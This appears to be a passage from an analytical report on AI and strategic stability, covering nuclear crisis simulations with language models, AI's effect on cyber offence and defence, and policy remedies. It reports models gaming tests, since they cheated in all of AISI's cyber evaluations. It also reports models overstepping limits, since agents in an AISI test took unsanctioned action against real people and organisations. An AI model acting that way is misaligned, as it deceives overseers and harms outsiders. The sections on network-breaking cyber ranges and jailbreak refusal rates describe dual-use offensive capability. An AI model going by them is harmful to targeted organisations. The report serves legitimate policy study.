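In a quiet year, few governments would fire missiles on a 9% chance that an attack is under way. In a crisis, an attack is more plausible even before an alarm. If the chance is 5% beforehand, one alarm raises it to 84%. In the earlier example of two states that each feared a first strike, a state with a large first-strike advantage did better to attack once the chance of being attacked passed 60%. For a state with a small advantage, the threshold was 90%. At 84%, the state with the large advantage fires after one alarm, although about one such alarm in six is false. The state with the small advantage waits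 for the second check, which would expose 99 of every 100 false alarms.

The second check adds much less evidence if it can make the same mistake as the sensor. Suppose half of the false alarms come from something that triggers both, such as an unusual reflection. Two positive results in a quiet year then mean only a 16% chance of attack, instead of 91%. Two AI programs trained on the same simulated attacks could share errors in this way, and a government might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

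### How a rival's speed removes the check

Suppose a rival's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive. The government needs 2 minutes to detect a launch, 10 for the second check, 8 for its leaders to decide and 4 to send out orders, or 24 in all. Then the rival deploys missiles that arrive in 16 minutes. The government can fit its procedure into that time in three ways:

| Change | Minutes needed | What it gives up |
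|---|---|---|
| Skip the second check | 14 | Protection against false alarms |
| Have software do the check in one minute | 15 | Human judgment in the check |
| Let a machine decide whether to fire | 16 | Human judgment in the decision |

It could also keep the old procedure and retaliate after the missiles land, but only if it has a second-strike capability.

Faster missiles also endanger the rival that deploys them, even if it wanted them for its own protection, because a government that skips checking whether a warning is real is more likely to fire at the rival by mistake. If both states deploy faster missiles, each takes away the time the other needs to recognise a false alarm.

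AI can have a similar effect without any change to nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz, the political scientist who proposed adoption-capacity theory, considers what happens if AI speeds up conventional warfare. A state may fear losing so quickly that its leaders have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might plan to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, or authorize commanders in advance to fire. Other fast weapons create this pressure too. According to Horowitz, AI differs because people are also tempted to hand the judgment to an algorithm, and people in a hurry already rely more on snap judgments.

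### Petrov and automation bias

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the system, though this is hard to know because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do and might have had doubts too. The case shows that a person's doubt can serve as a second check when there is little time for other checks.

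Oko did not use machine learning, but an AI system could make such errors harder to catch. Real nuclear attacks are too rare to supply training data, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulated ones, and nobody could be sure how well it would handle a real attack. An adversary might also deceive or hack the system. A military that trusted it completely might cut the number of watch officers, or keep them but find that they no longer questioned its alarms.

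Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better than those with it, who missed events that it failed to point out and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other fully reliable information. Horowitz also blames automation bias for incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft, saying their crews had false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

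These cases suggest that keeping a person in the procedure is not enough. If an officer always approves what the machine recommends, he adds delay but no information. To act as Petrov did, he needs time to think, another source of evidence, and permission to disagree.

### When people trust the machine too much or too little

Horowitz argues that the danger changes over a technology's life because people misjudge how effective it is. Early on, enthusiasm leads them to expect more than the technology can do, so they are prone to automation bias. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust the technology less than its improved performance warrants, which he calls a trust gap. With experience, their expectations may come to match its performance.

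The false-alarm example shows how much these beliefs matter. The sensor's real false-alarm rate is still 1%, but its operators may believe something else:

| False-alarm rate the operators believe | Apparent chance of attack after one alarm, quiet year | Apparent chance after one alarm, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (too much trust) | 50% | 98% |
| 1% (correct) | 9% | 84% |
| 10% (too little trust) | 1% | 34% |

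Operators who trust a sensor too much will treat a single alarm in a crisis as nearly certain and see little need for a second check. Those who trust it too little will be less ready to fire on one alarm, and Horowitz accepts that a little distrust could guard against automation bias in missile detection. But distrust can also be dangerous if it leads people to disbelieve software that has correctly identified a false alarm.

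Horowitz supports his claim of a trust gap with an example from the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready for use. Their caution probably hurt the army's performance. He acknowledges that the three stages are a simplified model, and some technologies never go through a period of hype. Users also learn at different times, so a person with little knowledge of AI may be overconfident in a system that specialists already understand well.

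The worst time for a capability to spread is while people still overestimate it. Armed forces that acquire it later might learn from early users' accidents, but only if those users disclose them. Otherwise, a latecomer could have a modern model and still be as overconfident as the early users were.

### Which states have reason to automate?

A state that is confident in its second-strike capability can wait for better information, since its missiles will survive an attack. Horowitz therefore expects such a state to have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. The threshold example supports this view, because a state that receives one alarm in a crisis waits if its first-strike advantage is small but fires if it is large. A faster but less reliable machine is worth more to a state that fears losing its weapons within minutes.

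He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could find automation more tempting than the United States would, since senior US officials have sounded unenthusiastic about it. The spread of the same software might then change little in Washington while giving an insecure government an option it badly wants.

Russia fits the argument less well. It has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, which Horowitz attributes to its perceived weakness in conventional forces, since that weakness makes it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. This is different from doubting that its nuclear forces would survive. Autocratic leaders may also want automation because a machine won't disobey an order or join a coup, so a dictator might automate even if his missiles were safe.

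Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test these predictions. States also have reasons to be cautious, because armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control over whether a conflict escalates. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

Outside the nuclear field, American policy puts more weight on speed. The US Department of War's January 2026 memorandum on AI treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where systems don't fully do what their makers intend. The memorandum states the department's priorities but doesn't show how commanders will use the systems, and adopting software quickly is different from letting it make quick decisions. Still, less time for testing before adoption could leave operators with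 a poorer idea of when to doubt the software.

### Language models in simulated crises

A government can keep humans in charge of launching weapons and still let a language model summarise intelligence or draft options. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but worry that models could still influence what reaches those humans. Several groups have run simulations to see what models would choose.

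*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now old. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Each model played three starting scenarios, ten times each. None of the models significantly de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and all tended to build up their nations' armed forces.

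GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. About 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, and it once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." This version lacked the training that makes commercial models follow instructions and avoid harm.

A higher escalation score in that experiment did not always mean more violence. Rivera and colleagues added up points for each model's actions, giving 60 for a nuclear action, 4 for a threatening gesture and −2 for a peaceful step. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points and took no violent action, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 although it sometimes used violence and even nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, so its minor provocations added up. The researchers call their work a proof of concept, not a full evaluation of the risks.

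*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in a two-sided simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose their actions simultaneously, and these could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

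At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves made the opponent back down only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest moves was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline but six of its eight with one. Twice it chose a step short of all-out nuclear war but ended up launching one, because a rule that simulated accidents randomly made some moves more extreme.

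But the model went through the same steps on every turn of these games, so a deadline did not give it less time to think. The model learned from the deadline when its last chance to avoid defeat would come. A model could respond to that by gambling even if it had a week to consider each move, so the result is better evidence of how models act when facing a last chance than of how they act when rushed. As Payne acknowledges, the deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so the stories could account for some of the difference.

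### Why a model's play is not a leader's

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side with enough territory won. Nuclear combat weakened both sides' forces, but the players had no cities to lose. Using nuclear weapons to win may therefore have been a sound strategy under these rules.

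Payne suggests that models may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He also raises the possibility that human leaders, who have had only 80 years with nuclear weapons, might prove less restrained under pressures they have not yet faced. Simulations without human players can't distinguish these explanations.

Small changes to a model's instructions or settings can also alter the outcome. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small open-weight model. Asking the model to reflect on ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But the test covered one model in one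 scenario, and an official who wanted aggressive options could presumably change the instructions to encourage escalation just as easily.

Jensen and colleagues tried to separate a model's general tendencies from its reaction to the details of one question. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and some of the wording, and asked each resulting question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

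The contrast with Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because his figure is the share of games that included nuclear use, not of choices. His games averaged almost 16 turns, with two players choosing on each turn. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The models, the scenarios or the goal of winning may explain the rest of the difference.

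When decisions are rushed, the most worrying result is how often the models contradicted themselves. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official with time to ask only once would see one confident recommendation and miss the disagreement that asking five times would reveal.

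Asking one model the same question again is still a poor substitute for an independent check, because five identical answers may only repeat the same mistake. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and did not let the models negotiate or ask for more information. They also warn against treating every difference as a bias. For example, models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, but those states have different strategies. These experiments show that the advice can depend on which model an official consults, how he words the question and whether he asks again. They do not show what a president would do with that advice.

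### Fast crises in finance

Financial markets have more experience with machines that react quickly to one another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. During the fall, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main share-index futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Even a pause that short can give traders time to reconsider, because they compete over millionths of a second.

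The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have argued that AI could also speed up wider financial crises. Suppose, for example, that a bank has $20 billion in cash and its depositors withdraw $10 billion a day. The cash lasts two days. A central bank that needs a day to decide whether the bank is sound could still save it. But if the depositors use AI software that reacts to the same warning signs at once, they might withdraw $10 billion an hour, and the bank would run out of cash in two hours, before the central bank had decided.

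Depositors in this position face an assurance game. Each would leave its money in the bank if it trusted the others to do so, but one depositor can't stop a run by waiting, and nobody wants to be last in the queue. Faster software gives each depositor a better chance of withdrawing first and leaves less time for anyone to restore confidence.

The comparison with war has limits. An exchange has authority over all its traders, so it can halt them together and cancel some trades afterwards. No one can impose a pause on two hostile states or undo a missile strike. Each state would have to trust the other to stop when trust between them was lowest.

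### When faster analysis gives time back

Horowitz also gives the case for optimism. If software recognises a launch sooner, leaders have more time to think carefully about their response. In the example with 30 minutes of warning, automating the second check saves nine minutes, so leaders could take 17 minutes over their decision instead of 8, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. Even with 16 minutes of warning, they would keep the 8 minutes they had before.

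Better warning software in one country need not reduce the time its rival has to decide, as a faster missile does. Each state benefits if the other can tell a false alarm from a real attack, because the other's mistaken launch would hit its cities. The spread of such software could therefore be a rare case in which a state is safer because its enemy has the same tool.

That depends on what states do with the minutes they save. A government that used them to shorten its own preparations for attack would again leave its rival with less time. The software must also be good enough to replace the slower check, but nobody can test it against real nuclear attacks. If it makes the same mistakes as the first sensor, leaders will have 17 minutes to consider a false alarm that the slower check might have caught.

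## Does spreading AI help attackers or defenders of computer systems?

A program that finds software flaws helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. As such programs spread, attacks get cheaper and defenders have less time to make repairs. In one well-known model, attackers benefit at first and defenders later, but the model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. In 2026 AI models became much better at breaking into test networks, but there is still no good measure of whether real attackers or defenders have gained more from them.

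### One tool, two users

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider read private data or take control of a machine. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day if the software's makers don't know about it, because they have had no days to fix it.

An attacker who finds a zero-day has to make it work against at least one target. Defenders have to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair, test that it doesn't break anything else, and get every user to install it. AI can help with the first three steps, but it can do less for a hospital that can't restart its monitors while patients are connected to them, or for a factory whose control software came from a company that has since closed.

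AI can also make small firms worth attacking. Suppose a criminal expects to make $500 on average by breaking into a small firm, since most such firms won't pay a ransom. The attack isn't worthwhile if a skilled person charges $10,000 for it, but it is if software can do it for $200. A firm that used to lose very little by leaving security flaws unfixed may now lose a lot.

Criminals are already using AI to prepare attacks. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who planned to attack many targets through a zero-day. Google was highly confident that they had used AI to develop the attack.

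### When both sides search harder

The offence–defence balance compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how this balance changes when both sides invest more. For example, an attacker can go round a wall that covers half a border, so doubling the wall's length gives the defender much more than twice the protection.

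In their model of software, the defender's systems contain *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random and independently of the other. The defender closes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can expect to be left with

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days, as long as *A* and *D* are no larger than *N*. The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw. ("The defender" here means everyone with an interest in repairing the software, including its maker.)

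Suppose a system has ten flaws. If the attacker and defender each find two, the attacker has on average 1.6 flaws to use that the defender hasn't fixed. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. When each finds more than five, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds, so the attacker has 1.6 again at eight and none at ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better search tool as if both sides had invested more. A tool that spreads to everyone should therefore help attackers until each side can find half of the flaws, and help defenders after that.

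Some kinds of conflict don't follow this pattern. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with a 50% chance of destroying it. On average, five out of ten missiles get through, and 50 out of 100. More spending on both sides always helps the attacker, because the same share of interceptors misses. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably works like this, since interceptors would get in one another's way if a ship fired too many at once.

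### When defenders find flaws but don't repair them

A flaw that defenders know about but haven't repaired is like a missile that the interceptor missed. Suppose defenders manage to close only a share *r* of the flaws they find before the attacker can use them. The attacker is then left with *A* × (*N* − *rD*)/*N* usable flaws. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | They repair 80% | They repair half |
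|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

If defenders repair 80% of the flaws they find, better tools start to help them only once each side can find more than six of the ten flaws, and the attacker always has some left to use. If defenders repair half, better tools help the attacker no matter how many flaws each side finds. In general, better tools start to help defenders once each side finds more than *N*/(2*r*) flaws, where *N* is the total number of flaws and *r* is the share of found flaws that defenders repair. Both sides can reach that point before finding every flaw only if *r* is above one-half. A tool that doubles the number of flaws defenders find may therefore help them little if the staff who install repairs were already overworked.

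Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear during the contest, but programmers keep adding code, and new code can bring new flaws. If programmers add four flaws a month and defenders remove a fifth of the existing flaws each month, the number of flaws settles at 20, or at five if defenders remove four-fifths. AI that writes code faster may also add flaws faster. At eight new flaws a month, defenders would have to remove twice the share to keep the total from rising. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this and expect a decisive advantage for defenders only if their tools find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

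Another of their assumptions, that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, may be too pessimistic for defenders. Two people who search by hand tend to find different flaws, whereas two copies of the same AI model may find many of the same ones. If each side finds five of ten flaws, the attacker finds an average of 2.5 that the defender missed when the searches are independent, but none when both sides find the same five. A defender might therefore prefer attackers to have the same tool it uses, provided that it runs the tool first and fixes the flaws it finds.

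### How long do defenders have?

The model has only one round, so it can't represent what happens during repairs. Suppose defenders get the tool first and use it to find a serious flaw in a widely used program. If they repair 10% of the still-vulnerable systems each week, the share still exposed after *t* weeks is 0.9*ᵗ*, which is 17% after 17 weeks and 4% after 30.

Those periods are roughly four and seven months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

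Small changes to the repair process make a large difference to how many systems are still exposed when attackers get an open model:

| Repair process | Still exposed after 17 weeks | Still exposed after 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of remaining systems a week | 17% | 4% |
| 5% a week | 42% | 21% |
| 10% a week, starting six weeks late | 31% | 8% |
| 10% a week, but 5% of systems can't be repaired | 21% | 9% |

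If an organisation has 20 of these systems and each independently has only a 4% chance of still being exposed, there is a 56% chance that an attacker can find at least one exposed system. Larger projects may not be finished in time. A news item listed by ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* says that GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, may need five years to build an AI-powered national cyber defence system.

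The estimate of four to seven months is also rough. On short tasks that test single skills, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as closed models from February, but in a longer simulated attack it matched a closed model from the previous November. The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse in that simulation than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best of its time. AISI adds that its tests probably understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

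Later evidence is mixed. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In December, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited a lag of four to six months for open models and expected them to match the cyber abilities of OpenAI's Astra models during 2027.

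### From disclosure to attack

Defenders have much less time than they used to to fix a flaw once it is public. When a software maker publishes a repair, it also reveals that the flaw exists, and attackers may be able to exploit it without a frontier model. The security company Mandiant put the average time from disclosure to exploitation at 63 days in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. If 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems were repaired each week, 39% would still be exposed after 63 days, compared with 93% after five days.

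Mandiant's averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most published flaws are never exploited. The averages also predate the models of 2026, so AI as capable as today's can't explain their fall. But they show that defenders were already losing time before these models arrived.

The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Following the advice carries a risk, because an organisation that installs patches within hours has little time to test them, and a faulty patch can stop a system, as an attack can.

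### What the test networks show

AISI builds simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model completed an average of 16 steps.

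By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It had also finished a second range, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that both models were well above that trend.

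These ranges had weak defences, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. AISI expected the range to last much longer than it did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra also solved the range every time it finished a run, at a typical cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

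A price of $168 is close to the $200 that made the small firm worth attacking, but a real attacker could not count on the same result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off some of the network's standard protections. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a fault in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no real users. But Help Net Security notes that the models might have done better with a bigger budget or a human guide, and many real companies have weaker security than the test network. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

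In September, the security company Irregular had reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%. If that result holds for real networks, AI may have helped attackers less than Zero Energy suggests against organisations with people watching for intruders.

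AISI has also reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an outside observer can't easily tell whether a high score reflects skill at attacking networks or at finding shortcuts in the test.

All of these tests measure attack, and there is less evidence on defence. In a two-week trial, AISI used several frontier models to look for wrong settings in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. This shows that the models can help defenders, but one trial in an expert organisation is weak evidence of how well a local council would manage.

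Attacks on real targets are also a poor measure of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because the news covers successful attacks but not flaws that defenders quietly repaired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that after the British attack, millions of benefit claimants still could not use many online services on the fifth day. These reports don't establish that the attackers would have failed without AI.

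### Should defenders get the tool first?

A developer whose model is good at finding software flaws can limit who uses it, sell it widely with safeguards, or publish its weights. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and, as Epoch AI reports, launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

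OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but restricted its cyber functions. It had been unable to rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find zero-days in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks without human help. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At those rates, someone who made five independent attempts would have a 36% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra and a 93% chance from Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which it can do only because users reach the model through its servers.

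The main argument for restricted release is that a developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw a model, whereas nobody can recall published weights. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open models. Open models also make attacks cheaper to attempt. At advertised prices, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model did not get as far.

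One argument for open release is that it helps defenders who would otherwise be left out. If a developer chooses which defenders get early access, it will probably choose large companies that already have good security teams. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending details of its security weaknesses to another company, and can adapt the model to its own systems. No supplier can change the model or take it away. Outside researchers can also study it in ways that a closed model doesn't allow.

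How much this matters depends on where the flaws are. If an early user finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, its maker can send a fix to everyone, including small firms that have never heard of the model. But the problems AISI found on its own platform were wrong settings, which no supplier's update would have fixed. To find such mistakes, each organisation needs access to a capable model or to somebody who will run one for it.

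GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, which suggests that one developer can gain little time by restricting its model alone. AISI saw both models' cyber ability jump in April 2026, so a closed rival caught up with Anthropic well before any open-weight model could. Sceptics of restriction cite these test results and the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch. This is weak evidence that such models are harmless, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers may take months to make use of a new tool.

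Keeping the weights private isn't enough to prevent misuse either. RUSI says that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. But this may partly be because misuse of closed models is more likely to be recorded, since their developers can see what customers do, while nobody sees what criminals do with open models on their own computers.

The repair example suggests a limited case for restriction. A head start is valuable if defenders use it, and most of the benefit comes early. If defenders repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each week, they protect 83% in the first 17 weeks and another 12% in the next 13. If nobody makes repairs, the same delay only postpones the attacks and keeps the tool from defenders who might have used it.

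### Breaking in to defend

Unlike criminals, states can have a defensive reason to break into networks. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the scholar Ben Buchanan argued that a state may enter a rival's networks to protect itself, for instance by learning what attacks the rival is planning. It may also want access ready for a future crisis, because breaking in can take months. A rival that discovers the intruder can't easily tell the intruder's purpose, since the same access could be used to gather information now or to cause damage later. If the rival responds by breaking into more networks, both states end up less secure.

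Suppose a government expects a rival to try to enter its power grid's network, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival would be there to attack rather than spy. It then finds the rival's software there. If a spy and an attacker were equally likely to leave that software, the government's estimate should stay at 20%. If a spy were half as likely as an attacker to leave it, the estimate should rise to 33%. Either way, the government has learned that its rival can reach the grid, and it may act on that even if it still thinks an attack is unlikely.

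AI could worsen the problem by making break-ins easier, so that states attempt more of them, or by helping states detect intruders they would once have missed. Theorists disagree about the wider effect. Garfinkel and Dafoe take no side, citing both Jervis's argument that states feel more threatened by one another when attacking is easy and work suggesting that easy attacks in cyberspace could support defence elsewhere.

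There is no good evidence yet that AI has made states break into one another's networks, or misread such break-ins, more often. States hide these operations, so a rise would be hard to see. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows how a misreading could happen. The institute runs cyber tests to help defend against attacks, and in 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If the agents had reached a foreign ministry, its security staff would have seen an intrusion from a British government body and might not have believed that nobody had ordered it.

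AI could also ease the dilemma by helping states find and repair flaws in their own systems. A government that can do this has less need to break into a rival's network to learn which flaws the rival plans to exploit. It would still have reason to break in to learn when an attack was coming.

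## What can make the safer choice pay again?

Each of the ten firms with the sales-email tool is $1.6 million a year worse off, and a firm that stopped alone would do even worse. Telling the firms about this harm won't help, because they would use the tool even if they fully understood the harm. A remedy has to change a firm's options, the payoff from each option, the time available, or what the firm believes the others will do. Changing only what firms believe about each other can be enough in an assurance game, but it won't change their choices in a trap.

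### A charge, a promise and an inspection

Using the tool is worth $4.7 million a year to a firm, whatever the other nine do. If the government charges $5 million a year for using it, all ten firms stop, nobody pays the charge, and each is $1.6 million better off. If the charge is only $3 million, using the tool is still worth $1.7 million, so all ten carry on. Each then loses $4.6 million unless the government gives the money back.

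The advantage of a charge over a ban is that it lets a firm keep using the tool when its gain exceeds the harm to others. Each user does $6.3 million of harm to the other nine firms. If the government charges exactly that amount, the ten firms stop, but an unusual firm that could make $8 million from the tool would pay the charge and carry on. The threat must also be believable. If inspectors catch only one user in five, the fine has to be above $23.5 million to have the same effect as a certain charge of $4.7 million.

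The firms could instead each promise not to use the tool as long as the others don't. But if nine firms keep that promise, the tenth gains $4.7 million by breaking it. To remove that incentive, each firm could leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if caught using the tool. A deposit of $5 million is enough if every breach is detected. If only half are, the deposit must be more than $9.4 million.

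The two states with drones need less. State A holds back if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too. Suppose A puts the chance at 60%. Inspectors who would find a hidden drone programme half the time then visit B and find nothing. A's confidence rises to 75%, so it holds back. Even a poor inspection can persuade a state to hold back when its confidence is already close to the threshold. If A had started at 20%, the same clean report would have raised its confidence only to 33%, which is too low for it to hold back.

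### Making a small lead worthless

One remedy, from share trading, is to change when orders are filled. Budish and his co-authors, who measured the race between Chicago and New York, proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrive in a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fill them together at a single price.

Suppose a $10 million link gives a trading firm a lead of one millisecond. Under continuous trading, that lead wins every race. Under batch auctions, it matters only in the 1% of cases when news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, too late for slower firms to react. If the whole trade is worth $75 million a year, the lead is then worth at most $750,000 a year, so nobody buys the link. In the other 99% of cases, all the firms see the news before the auction. They have to compete on price,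 and the trader whose offer was out of date either gets a fair price for it or has time to withdraw it.

The case for this remedy rests mainly on theory and on measurements of what the races cost. The London study estimates that ending the races would cut a trading cost by 17%, but auctions might not achieve the whole saving. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it moved to continuous trading. So batch auctions can work, but an exchange may not want to keep them. Exchanges also sell fast connections, which auctions would make less valuable. And if only one exchange changes its rules, firms can keep racing at the others.

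The idea wouldn't work nearly as well for AI, where it would mean allowing new frontier models onto the market only on fixed dates, say once a quarter. A developer that finishes two weeks before its rival would usually release on the same day as the rival. But about 15% of the time a release date would fall between the two finishing dates, and the developer would then have 13 weeks without competition. Its average lead would therefore be two weeks, the same as without fixed dates. A developer's lead keeps earning money for as long as it lasts, whereas auctions in share trading make firms that arrive in the same batch give up the prize by bidding against each other.

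### Liability and audits

The AI developer in an earlier example weighed a pause costing $300 million against an incident that would cost it $5 billion and other people $45 billion. If the law made the developer pay for all the harm, it would pause even if doing so cut the risk of an incident by only 0.6 percentage points, rather than the six needed before. No official would have to decide how long it should test.

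Real liability is weaker than this. If the victims win in court only one time in three, the developer's expected cost is $20 billion and its threshold is 1.5 points. The threshold is the same if the victims always win but the company goes bankrupt after paying out $20 billion. Liability does little to prevent the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage.

California is testing how much liability an AI developer faces. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and calls the breach one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

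The size of that penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, far less than a six-week delay would cost. If each of a million misled customers counted as one, it would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking away those profits would directly reduce the incentive to hurry.

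OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Whatever its legal merit, this reply points to a difficulty for deterrence, since a penalty on one developer changes its rivals' choices only if they expect to be penalized too.

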